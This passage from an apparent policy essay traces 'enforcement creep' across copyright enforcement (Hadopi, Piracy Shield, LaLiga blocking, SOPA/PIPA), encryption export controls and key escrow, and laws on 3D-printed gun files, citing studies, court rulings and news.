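France tried to make enforcement cheap enough to reach millions of people. Its 2009 law created an agency, Hadopi, to punish subscribers who let others use their connection for piracy. An IP address identifies a household's connection but not the person using it, so it was difficult to prove who had copied a film. The law avoided this problem by making subscribers responsible for securing their connections. Volokh's readers expected governments to take a similar approach with traffic cameras, fining a car's owner when the camera could not identify the driver.

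The procedure had three steps:

1. Agents working for copyright owners joined file-sharing networks, recorded the addresses of people sharing their works and passed them to Hadopi. The agency obtained the subscriber's name from the internet provider and sent a warning by email.
2. If the agents found the same connection again within six months, Hadopi sent another email and a registered letter.
3. If they found it once more within a year, the subscriber faced punishment.

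The original bill let the agency itself cut off the household's internet access for between two months and a year (Conseil constitutionnel, *Decision no. 2009-580 DC of 10 June 2009*, 2009). The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down this power. It held that the freedom of expression in the Declaration of 1789 now includes access to online services, so only a court could take that access away. It also objected that subscribers would have to prove their innocence. *Internet piracy and the European political and legal orders* explains that a subscriber whose connection someone else had used could escape punishment only by showing that the other person had acted fraudulently.

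For the moment Hadopi could only send warnings, which the culture minister, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, called the "preventive and educational aspect" of its work. In September 2009 parliament passed a second law that gave judges the power to impose punishments. A judge could fine subscribers up to €1,500 for failing to secure their internet connection and suspend their access for up to a month.

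Hadopi sent its first warnings in October 2010. By mid-2013 it had sent about 2 million first warnings and 200,000 second ones. Judges had ordered only one disconnection under the rule on unsecured connections, for 15 days, and it was apparently never carried out. In July 2013 the government abolished disconnection for this offence but kept the fine. French press reports in 2020 put the agency's total public funding at about €82 million and the fines at about €87,000. By then it had sent more than 12 million warnings, at a cost of under €7 each, ignoring its other work.

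Only about one in ten people who received a first warning from Hadopi received a second, but this does not show that the others stopped pirating. The agents monitored only peer-to-peer networks, so they could not tell a household that had given up piracy from one that had switched to an illegal streaming site. Legal challenges have continued. In a June 2026 article collected in Masnick and Moody's *piracy shield*, Glyn Moody suggested that the latest court ruling might end the scheme.

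American internet providers set up a milder version by agreement. Under the Copyright Alert System, which began in February 2013, five large providers sent customers up to six alerts and could then slow their connections temporarily, but did not have to disconnect anyone. The system sent 1.3 million alerts in its first ten months, fewer than 3% of them at the final stage. It closed in January 2017, after a lawyer for the film studios conceded that it could not deal with the most persistent infringers.

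### Did the threat of punishment raise sales?

Brett Danaher and colleagues (2014) compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in five other European countries. French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the others, with larger increases in heavily pirated genres such as rap. But the rise began in spring 2009, when France was still debating the bill, about a year and a half before the first warning. Publicity alone may have frightened people away from piracy, or something else may have raised French sales at the same time. The larger increases in heavily pirated genres support the first explanation.

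By contrast, a survey of about 2,000 French internet users by Michael Arnold and colleagues (2014) found that Hadopi had not deterred people from piracy or reduced how much they pirated, and that some had moved to channels the agency did not monitor. The two studies measure different things, and survey answers about illegal behaviour are less reliable than sales records, so Danaher's evidence is somewhat stronger on sales.

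Sweden provides a better test of how long the fear of being caught lasts. From April 2009, copyright owners there could ask a court to make internet providers identify file-sharers. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such change. Over the next six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. Then both effects almost disappeared, which Adermon and Liang attribute to weak enforcement. People seem to have thought at first that they were likely to be caught, then learned that they were not, which is consistent with Nagin's evidence on certainty.

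### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

Because users were hard to deter, the industry turned to websites. Two American bills of 2011, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), would have let the government obtain court orders against foreign pirate sites. The orders would have required internet providers to block those sites, search engines to remove links to them, and payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with them. SOPA would also have let the government take action against people who offered tools for bypassing the blocks.

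The blocking would have worked through the domain name system, or DNS, which translates a site's name into the IP address of its server. Engineers objected that making providers give false answers would conflict with new security measures designed to detect them. Civil-liberties groups objected that a whole site could be blocked because of some of its pages, and technology companies objected to the cost and legal risk.

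On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia replaced its articles for 24 hours with a page protesting two bills, SOPA and PIPA, and thousands of other sites joined in. Google collected millions of signatures. Several sponsors withdrew their support, and within two days the leaders of both chambers had shelved the bills. Companies and users had not stopped earlier expansions of copyright law, but these bills would have put the burden on intermediaries, which could show their opposition to nearly everyone who used the internet. Van der Sar reports in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* that blocking by American internet providers was not considered again until January 2025.

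### Closing and blocking websites

European courts had gone ahead without such a fight. British judges ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a leading index of BitTorrent files, in 2012, and then dozens of other sites. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of British blocks by comparing people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all:

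| Round | Sites blocked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 | Users moved to other pirate sites or used a VPN; no clear rise in legal viewing |
| 2013 | 19 | Use of paid streaming sites rose by 12% among affected users |
| 2014 | 53 | Total piracy fell by 22% among affected users; visits to paid streaming sites rose by 6% |

A VPN, or virtual private network, sends a customer's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the customer's internet provider cannot see or block the final destination. The figures come from successive versions of the research, which comes from a university centre that receives money from the film industry. Comparing heavy and light users of pirate sites is sensible, but the two groups may differ in other ways. If the results are right, enforcers have a reason to keep blocking more sites, because users switch to other sites when only one is blocked, but find piracy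 inconvenient when many are.

Other studies also found displacement when only one site was blocked or closed. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues cite Dutch research which found that a court-ordered block of The Pirate Bay did not change the share of the population using it. In June 2011 police closed kino.to, the main illegal streaming site in Germany. Luis Aguiar and colleagues (2018) compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries and found that users soon moved to other illegal sites. The market split among several of these sites, which would make the next closure more expensive or less effective. An earlier version of the study estimated that piracy fell by 30% in the first four weeks, while the use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5%.

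Closing a very large site may do more. Danaher and Michael Smith found that digital film revenue at two studios rose by 6.5 to 8.5% across 12 countries in the 18 weeks after American authorities shut down the file host Megaupload in January 2012. The increases were larger where Megaupload had been more popular. The overall gain was still modest for an operation that involved arrests in New Zealand and the seizure of servers.

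### What legal services did

Making legal copies easier to get also reduced piracy, without any new restriction. When the television network NBC removed its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, Danaher and colleagues (2010) found that piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% relative to other networks' programmes. Many viewers had evidently been willing to pay, and turned to piracy when they could no longer buy the programmes on iTunes.

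Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel studied Spotify, which offers music streaming free with advertisements or by paid subscription. They estimated that every 47 additional streams replaced one track that people would otherwise have obtained without paying. Streaming also replaced some purchases, about one track for every 137 streams, so the industry's total recorded-music revenue changed little in the period they studied.

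A randomised experiment supports a more cautious conclusion about films. Miguel Godinho de Matos and colleagues (2018) gave some BitTorrent-using households 45 days of free access to a package of films and series. On average, these households downloaded about 4% less from the internet but were no less likely to use BitTorrent. Only those whose tastes matched the package became less likely to use it, by 18%. Piracy thus fell where the legal service had what people wanted. Music services offer nearly every song in one place, whereas films, series and especially live sport are spread across competing subscriptions. Enforcement has since expanded most in sport.

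### Blocking in thirty minutes

A pirated stream of a football match loses most of its value when the match ends, so a court order that takes weeks comes too late. To block streams faster, Italy began operating a platform called Piracy Shield in February 2024. Copyright owners submit the IP addresses and domain names of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the providers nor the communications regulator, AGCOM, checks the requests first.

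This speed caused errors from the start. In its first month the platform blocked an address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, and made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. Many unrelated sites can share one address, so blocking it cuts off all of them. In October 2024 a copyright owner submitted part of Google's network for blocking, which cut off Google Drive for several hours.

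Sommese and colleagues reconstructed the secret list of blocks from a leaked copy and checked it against official and industry websites. By June 2025 the list included 10,918 addresses, nearly 99% of them still blocked. They found 510 working websites unrelated to streaming that were wholly or partly inaccessible, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery. Another 665 had been affected earlier. The average block on an affected domain lasted about 320 days, and because the list was secret, owners often had no way of knowing they were on it. These are minimum figures, since the researchers could not see every site.

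Many streamers probably switched addresses. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that the researchers could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the list, though some of these changes may have been routine. About three-quarters of the blocked addresses were in the European Union, where copyright owners could have tried to pursue the operators directly.

Italy responded by widening the system. In October 2024 parliament extended the blocking duty to VPN and DNS providers, wherever they were based, and allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. In March 2025 AGCOM added live films and television series to the system. Cloudflare refused to comply, and Biondi's *Online piracy, Agcom fines Cloudflare more than 14 million* reports that AGCOM fined it more than €14 million, or 1% of its global turnover, in January 2026.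 A court upheld the fine in July, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, and Cloudflare said it would appeal.

Some evidence suggests that the Italian campaign works. *Italy* (Pekic, 2026) reports an industry survey in which 37% of Italians admitted to piracy in 2025, about 20 million people, 7% fewer than in 2023. But a campaign that makes people afraid of fines may also make them less willing to admit piracy in a survey. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that one of AGCOM's own commissioners disputes the platform's official figures.

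### Spain and France

In December 2024 a Barcelona court allowed LaLiga, the Spanish football league, to have internet providers block IP addresses during matches. The blocks began in February 2025 and returned with the new season in September 2026 (Camiña, *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, 2026). They are shorter than Italy's but affect far more sites. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* compared tests that volunteers ran on Spanish networks between January and June 2026 with tests from Germany. About 554,500 of 9.2 million popular domains were blocked at some point during matches, including the sites of Amnesty International branches and the Australian Senate.

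The blocks affected so many domains because many websites share the same IP address. Around 90% of the affected domains were on Cloudflare's network, and blocking between 4 and 20 addresses in a single hour affected more than 400,000 domains. The European Union's intellectual property office had recommended in 2023 that such blocks exclude addresses known to be shared. Cloudflare paid for part of OONI's research, and LaLiga disputes the method, but the researchers counted an address as blocked only if it worked from Germany and failed more than 90% of the time in Spain.

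LaLiga estimates that piracy costs Spanish clubs €600–700 million a year, and says the blocks are court-approved and not indiscriminate. Opponents have not managed to stop the blocks. Van der Sar reports in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that the court refused on 27 November 2026 to hear a cybersecurity association's challenge, without ruling on whether the blocks are lawful. A few weeks earlier, the blocks had cut off the customer support forum of Movistar, whose parent company had helped obtain the court order.

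The search for new intermediaries is clearest in France. Internet providers there blocked illegal sports streams through their own DNS servers, but customers could avoid the block by switching to a public DNS service. In May 2024, at the request of the broadcaster Canal+, a Paris court ordered Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block about 117 domain names on their public DNS services. Cisco withdrew its service from France. Customers could still use a VPN, so in May 2025 the court ordered five large VPN companies to block about 200 sites. Spanish courts issued similar orders against NordVPN and Proton VPN in February 2026. Each step extended enforcement to new companies because customers were using their services to evade the previous step, so these orders meet the test for enforcement creep better than any other copyright measure against file-sharing.

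### Cox v. Sony and the new American bills

American law moved in the other direction for internet providers. Sony and other music companies had sent Cox, a large provider, more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music, and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). An appeals court threw out the award but upheld part of the verdict. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement, either by encouraging it or by offering a service tailored to it. Continuing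 to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough.

The ruling weakens the main reason that American providers had to disconnect customers accused of piracy. It also makes blocking by court order more attractive to copyright owners, although Congress had returned to that idea more than a year earlier. In September 2026 members introduced two rival bills, which Van der Sar, in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*, compares:

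| | American Copyright Protection Act | DEFEND IP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers covered | Those with at least 100,000 monthly users or subscribers | Those with at least 50,000 subscribers |
| VPNs | Covered | Companies that provide only VPNs are exempt |
| DNS services | Covered above the same user threshold | Only public services with revenue above $100 million |
| Test for a pirate site with some legal use | "Only limited" significant commercial purpose beyond infringement | "No" significant commercial purpose beyond infringement |
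| Compensation for wrongful blocks | Up to $250,000, if the copyright owner made the error | None |

Both bills apply only to foreign sites and require a court order. Their main sponsors in the House, Darrell Issa and Zoe Lofgren, were prominent opponents of SOPA. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier efforts to a lack of due process, threats to free speech and overly broad powers. It presents the DEFEND IP Act as a more careful version that lets providers choose the least intrusive way to block sites.

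Issa's bill shows how coverage can grow before a law is passed. A 2025 draft left out VPNs and exempted providers with 1% or less of the broadband market. The version Issa introduced covers VPNs and drops the exemption. Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, argues that site-blocking is a deeply flawed idea that would undermine basic internet infrastructure. The Italian and Spanish errors support this warning, though both came mainly from blocking shared IP addresses, which neither bill requires.

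### Milder for some users, wider for everyone

Copyright enforcement did become milder for many users as it spread to more intermediaries, but the pattern is uneven:

| Dimension | Where enforcement tightened | Where it loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished | French subscribers with unsecured connections (2009); makers of tools for breaking digital locks (1998) | American record companies stopped mass lawsuits (2008) |
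| What is covered | Live films and series on Piracy Shield (2025) | Periodic exemptions for breaking digital locks |
| How severe the penalties are | Higher American statutory damages (1999) | France ended disconnection for unsecured connections (2013) |
| Which third parties must police | Internet providers, then DNS services, VPNs and content networks | *Cox v. Sony* (2026) |
| How far ordinary people are monitored | Agents recorded file-sharers' addresses for Hadopi | The Copyright Alert System closed (2017) |

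The penalties still in law are severe. American statutory damages have not fallen since 1999, and a pornography producer, Strike 3 Holdings, now files thousands of lawsuits a year against BitTorrent users. Italy fined 3,359 users and blocked 139,000 sites between February 2024 and August 2026, according to Zazoom's *Pirateria audiovisiva in due anni oscurati 139mila siti e multati 3.359 utenti* (2026). If 20 million Italians were pirating, the chance of a fine was about 1 in 6,000 over the period, or 1 in 15,000 a year. That is a third of the American file-sharer's yearly risk, and the penalty is much smaller. Yet 60% in the Italian industry survey thought they were likely to be caught.

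Blocking can work without the kind of monitoring that drug laws brought, because an internet provider can block an address for all its customers without recording who tried to reach it. However, OONI found that something on one Spanish network, Digi Mobil, was intercepting encrypted connections and presenting a false security certificate, a technique that can expose what people read and send.

Enforcement has also come to harm people who never pirated anything. A file-sharer whom the record companies sued in 2003 at least knew about the lawsuit and could hire a lawyer. A Portuguese hosting company whose IP address Italy's Piracy Shield had blocked discovered the problem in May 2024, when its emails stopped reaching Italian customers. It requested and received a new address without learning why the old one had failed.

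## Export controls on encryption software

Encryption programs are easy to copy and share, and in the 1990s American programs spread around the world despite a law against exporting them. The FBI then asked Congress to control encryption inside the United States as well. Congress didn't, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the export controls.

### Codes as munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Breaking German and Japanese codes helped the Allies in the Second World War, and for decades afterwards the main users of strong encryption were armies, spies and diplomats. The US government therefore classed it as a munition, which companies could export only with a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and had an interest in keeping strong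 codes out of foreign hands. According to the House of Representatives' *House Report 106-117*, policy did not restrict anyone inside the country from using, selling or importing encryption.

A key is a number, and its length in bits (binary digits) determines how many possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. This table shows how long a full search would take for someone who can try every 40-bit key in an hour:

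| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 hour |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 7.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.5 × 10²² years |

From 1992 companies could get quick permission to export ordinary software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. Customers abroad therefore relied on the weak version to protect their credit card numbers. Many Americans used it too, because it was easier to obtain. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the 40-bit version, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

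### PGP and the Clipper chip

In January 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding statement that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Congress never adopted the statement, but it prompted Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, to rush out Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with 128-bit keys. Zimmermann released it that June, other people posted it online, and copies soon spread abroad.

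In 1993 federal investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. The law was unclear about whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as an export. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. The following year, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

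The Clinton administration had meanwhile offered companies strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which was designed to encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. The chip relied on key escrow, meaning that someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. The manufacturer gave each chip a secret key and split it into two parts, and two government agencies each held one. At the start of a call, the chip sent its serial number and the temporary key for that call, which was locked with the chip's secret key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could use the serial number to obtain both parts of the secret key, unlock the temporary key and listen.

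Buying the chip was voluntary, so criminals could use other encryption. Officials recognized this in briefing papers from early 1993, which the government later had to release. The papers said such a system would work only if every encryption product included it, which would require legislation.

Clipper also had a technical flaw: the chip used a code of only 16 bits to check the data it transmitted for the police. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try values until some meaningless data passed the check, and so use Clipper's strong encryption without giving the government access. The search took about 42 minutes on average, which was too long for a phone call but short enough for an email. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the administration turned to "key recovery", under which private companies could hold the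 spare keys.

### A panel of insiders recommends relaxation

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. The council's committee of 16 included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. In May 1996 the committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Officials had given most of the members classified briefings, which answered the argument that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets. The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax the export controls but not abolish them. It also wanted the government to try key escrow on its own systems before promoting it to others.

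At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and the government stopped treating it as a munition. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop key recovery. The Commerce Department's rules normally exempted freely available software, but Clinton's order denied encryption programs that exemption, so posting one online still required a licence.

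### The 1997 attempt to control encryption at home

The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act began as a bill to loosen these controls and guarantee Americans' right to use any encryption they liked. It was doing well in the House of Representatives in the summer of 1997. In *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997), the computer-industry association CCIA welcomed the committee's unanimous vote in July, which came after members had rejected an amendment that would have weakened the bill.

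Then the FBI asked for guaranteed access to encrypted data within the United States. In September the Intelligence Committee approved a version of the bill that did almost the opposite of what its sponsors had intended. The House Intelligence Committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption ("SAFE") Act of 1997* (1997) would have changed the law on all five dimensions:

| Dimension | Law in 1997 | The committee's version |
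|---|---|---|
| Who can be punished | Unlicensed exporters | Also people who sold encryption without police access, or used any encryption to commit a federal crime |
| What is covered | Exported products | Also products for sale or use in the United States |
| How severe the penalties are | None for selling encryption at home | Up to 5 years in prison for selling it without police access |
| Which third parties must police | Phone companies had to make wiretaps possible, but not to break codes whose keys they lacked | Public network providers and software makers had to make immediate decryption possible |
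| How far ordinary people are monitored | Police could intercept a message with legal authority but might be unable to read it | Police could read it without the user's knowledge |

The new rules would have applied after 31 January 2000. To have material decrypted, government lawyers would have had to convince a court only that it was relevant to an investigation, although the police would still have needed separate authority to intercept it. Users would normally have learned about the decryption within 90 days. If the attorney general sued a company for distributing a non-compliant product, the court would have had to stop distribution immediately, before deciding the case.

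Even this bill would have let people go on using any encryption product they already had, and millions of copies of older programs, including PGP, would have remained in circulation. A criminal could also have written a program for private use. If the bill had passed, the FBI might well have come back to ask for a ban on using the old programs.

The committee's version clearly meets two of the three conditions for enforcement creep, since it was separate from the export controls and reached people whom those controls had left alone. Whether it meets the third, that its supporters argued from evasion, depends on which law people were evading. In Mondaq's *Rep Solomon Expresses Strong Opposition to SAFE*, Gerald Solomon, who chaired the House Rules Committee, argued that police could already search property or intercept messages with a judge's approval, and that key recovery would "safeguard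 the status quo". He did not complain about illegal exports. On this view, encryption was a way to evade wiretaps. Congress had required phone companies to make their networks easy to tap in 1994, and the 1997 version would have closed the gap that encryption left in that law. It was therefore a better example of creep in wiretap law than in export control. But the Senate statement of 1991 and the briefing papers of 1993 show that some officials wanted compulsory access before Clipper failed, so evasion did not create the demand, though it may have strengthened it.

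The attempt failed in the Commerce Committee. According to *Oxley/Manton defeated 35-16* (Seiger, 1997), members rejected a similar FBI-backed amendment by that margin and voted instead to set up a national centre to help police deal with encryption. CCIA (1997) and 16 other associations, representing banks, retailers and manufacturers as well as technology firms, lobbied for the original bill. Civil-liberties groups opposed any domestic controls in EPIC's *An Open Letter to Members of the House Commerce Committee* (1997).

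But the original bill didn't pass either. McCullagh (1997), in *Congress to compromise away crypto-rights, from ComDaily*, relayed a trade-press report that Solomon would not let the bill reach the House floor without key recovery. Solomon could block the relaxation of export controls because he controlled the agenda, but his opponents had the votes to stop him from getting a stricter law in exchange.

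### Whether code is speech

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. When he wanted to publish its source code with a scientific paper, the State Department told him he needed a licence. A federal district court ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts almost never allow. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, but the judges stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999).

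According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court soon withdrew that ruling to rehear the case with more judges. Before it could, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but a judge dismissed his case in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him.

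Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. According to AJR's *First Amendment Watch*, the government told him that he could print a program in a textbook but needed a licence to export it in electronic form. A district judge ruled against Junger, reasoning that source code exists to perform a task rather than to communicate ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They also said that the government can regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

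The judges did not decide whether the export rules passed this test. They told the lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new rules at all. They also left open how much protection compiled code deserves, since people can run it but can hardly read it. Publishers of gun files have since made similar free-speech claims.

### How published software escaped control

In 1998 the U.S. government stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit encryption. In January 2000 it let companies sell retail encryption software with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Sales to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, remained illegal. Anyone could put freely available source code online without a review, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address. Later that year the Commerce Department extended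 this rule to compiled programs built from public source code.

The department removed most published encryption software from its export regulations in stages, and in 2021 it dropped most of the remaining notice requirements, except for software that uses non-standard methods. Published encryption software thus received most of the exemption that Clinton had denied it in 1996. The department does not generally control software that its owner has published for anyone to obtain, because a licence cannot keep a public file from foreigners and a rule against publishing it would raise the problem of prior restraint. The same exemption is now important for published AI weights. Companies that sell closed encryption products must still classify them, file reports and obtain some licences.

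### Why the government retreated

Foreign supply had made the controls expensive and ineffective. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. A foreign bank that could not buy strong encryption from an American company could buy it from a German or Israeli one. But drugs also come from abroad, and Congress responded to that supply with longer sentences and more seizures.

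A more important difference was that legitimate businesses needed encryption. Online shops and banks used it to protect card numbers and accounts, so the government could not treat strong encryption as something only criminals wanted. Software companies could also show that they were losing sales, and they had the money and organisation to lobby Congress effectively. By 1999 more than half of House members were sponsoring a new version of the SAFE Act.

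The courts probably had the most influence on the rules for source code. The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, and the new rules took effect before the rehearing. Loosening the controls reduced the risk of a defeat that would have limited the government's powers over other software. But the courts can't be the only reason the government retreated, because it began relaxing its limits on commercial products before any appeals court had ruled.

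These pressures all peaked in the same few years, so it is hard to say whether any one of them would have been enough alone. Foreign supply and commercial demand probably gave the government its reasons to retreat, while an organised industry made it harder to refuse. To compensate for the loss of control, the administration asked Congress for $80 million for an FBI centre to help investigators with encrypted evidence.

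### A weakness that outlived the rule

The old limits left weak encryption in software long after companies had any legal reason to include it. For RSA, a method for exchanging keys, American companies had been able to export keys of only 512 bits, and many web servers still offered them in 2015 to support old browsers. In March of that year, researchers in France, Spain and the United States announced an attack called FREAK that exploited these short keys.

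An attacker who controlled a Wi-Fi network, for example, could intercept a browser's request for a secure connection and change it into a request for the export version. The server would reply with a 512-bit key, which browsers with a particular bug accepted even though they hadn't requested it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing power, and read or alter the traffic. Servers often used the same key for hours or days, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

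At first, more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's own public site. Browser makers soon fixed the bug, and nobody has shown that criminals used the attack on a large scale. Still, a rule meant to weaken only foreigners' encryption had put Americans at risk fifteen years after the government abandoned it.

### Britain's notice to Apple

Governments have continued to seek access to encrypted data, mostly by putting duties on the companies that store or carry it. A British law of 2016 allows the home secretary to give a company a secret "technical capability notice", which can require it to remain able to hand over readable data. The government gave one to Apple, which offered an optional feature, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the keys to a customer's cloud storage on the customer's own devices, so Apple can't read the contents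 even if a court orders it to.

Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025 and challenged the notice. Ministers refused for almost two years to say whether the notice existed, although American politicians discussed it openly. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported that the British government issued a new order within weeks.

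On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, confirmed that the British government had served Apple with an encryption notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that the tribunal rejected the argument that confirming the notice would damage national security. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), explain that they dismissed Apple's first claim after circumstances changed and that Apple brought a second in July 2026. Both sides expect the main hearing in the first half of 2027.

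The government said terrorists and child abusers must not be able to "operate beyond the reach of the law" and that the notice only requires Apple to maintain an ability it has used to help the police for years. The government justified the notice by pointing to people who evade the law, but it affected every British customer who wanted the feature. Parliament had already created the power in 2016, so the notice is an aggressive use of an existing law and only a partial case of enforcement creep.

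### The European proposal to scan messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required companies to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse. The European Union has still not agreed on it. A temporary law lets companies search unencrypted messages, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The EU reinstated the temporary law in July 2026, as Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) reported.

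By late November negotiators had provisionally left end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, out of the permanent law too. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a leaked German cable in which at least nine governments wanted to let companies search for new abuse images and adults grooming children, as well as images already in police databases. The European Parliament wanted searches to cover only known material and, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, insisted that they target particular users with a judge's permission.

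In a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which is chairing the talks between governments, proposed removing the explicit exemption for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary searches (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on people's own phones before encrypting them. This practice, known as client-side scanning, would leave the encryption intact but defeat much of its purpose.

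Dropping the exemption for encrypted messages would let companies monitor ordinary people far more. This is a weaker example of enforcement creep, because the arguments for scanning reported from the leaked cable were not about offenders using encryption. Spain's representative pointed to abuse videos on TikTok, and the European Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching on a large scale. Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December 2026 but still disagree on the main points. If they fail, the temporary law and its exemption will continue until April 2028.

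## Laws against printed-gun files and the printers that use them

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a small company in Texas, published the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. A 3D printer could make nearly all its parts. Within days the State Department told the company to remove the files while officials decided whether it needed an export licence, since foreigners could download them. The company complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times and were posting copies elsewhere. The design is still easy to find online. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's analysis of AB 2047, the quality of printed guns has improved significantly since the Liberator.

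Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the government was violating its right to free speech. In June 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let the company publish its files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia immediately sued to stop this, more states joined them, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked online publication. The company's founder, Cody Wilson, then began selling the files to Americans by post, which the order did not prevent.

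In 2020 the government moved control of most gun exports to the Commerce Department, as it had done with encryption in 1996. The department still requires a licence to post a gun file online if a printer or milling machine can use the file directly. It therefore controls published gun files more strictly than published encryption software.

### From sharing files to having them

Export rules do little to stop Americans from sharing files with one another, so some states passed their own laws. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer. Crimes of that grade usually carry a sentence of three to five years in prison.

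Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's enforcement, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the state. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that the court found no First Amendment protection for purely functional computer code. The court in *Junger v. Daley* had extended that protection to encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A publisher of gun files would therefore do better to show that people read and discuss the files than to argue that all code is speech.

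New Jersey has since gone further with a 2026 law that bans unlicensed people from possessing the files at all. The state can enforce a ban on distribution only against senders it can identify and bring to court, and many senders are anonymous or abroad. Banning possession also lets police charge people who merely have the files. The state may have passed the second law because the first was easy to evade, or because printed guns were becoming more common, so it is a likely but unproven case of enforcement creep.

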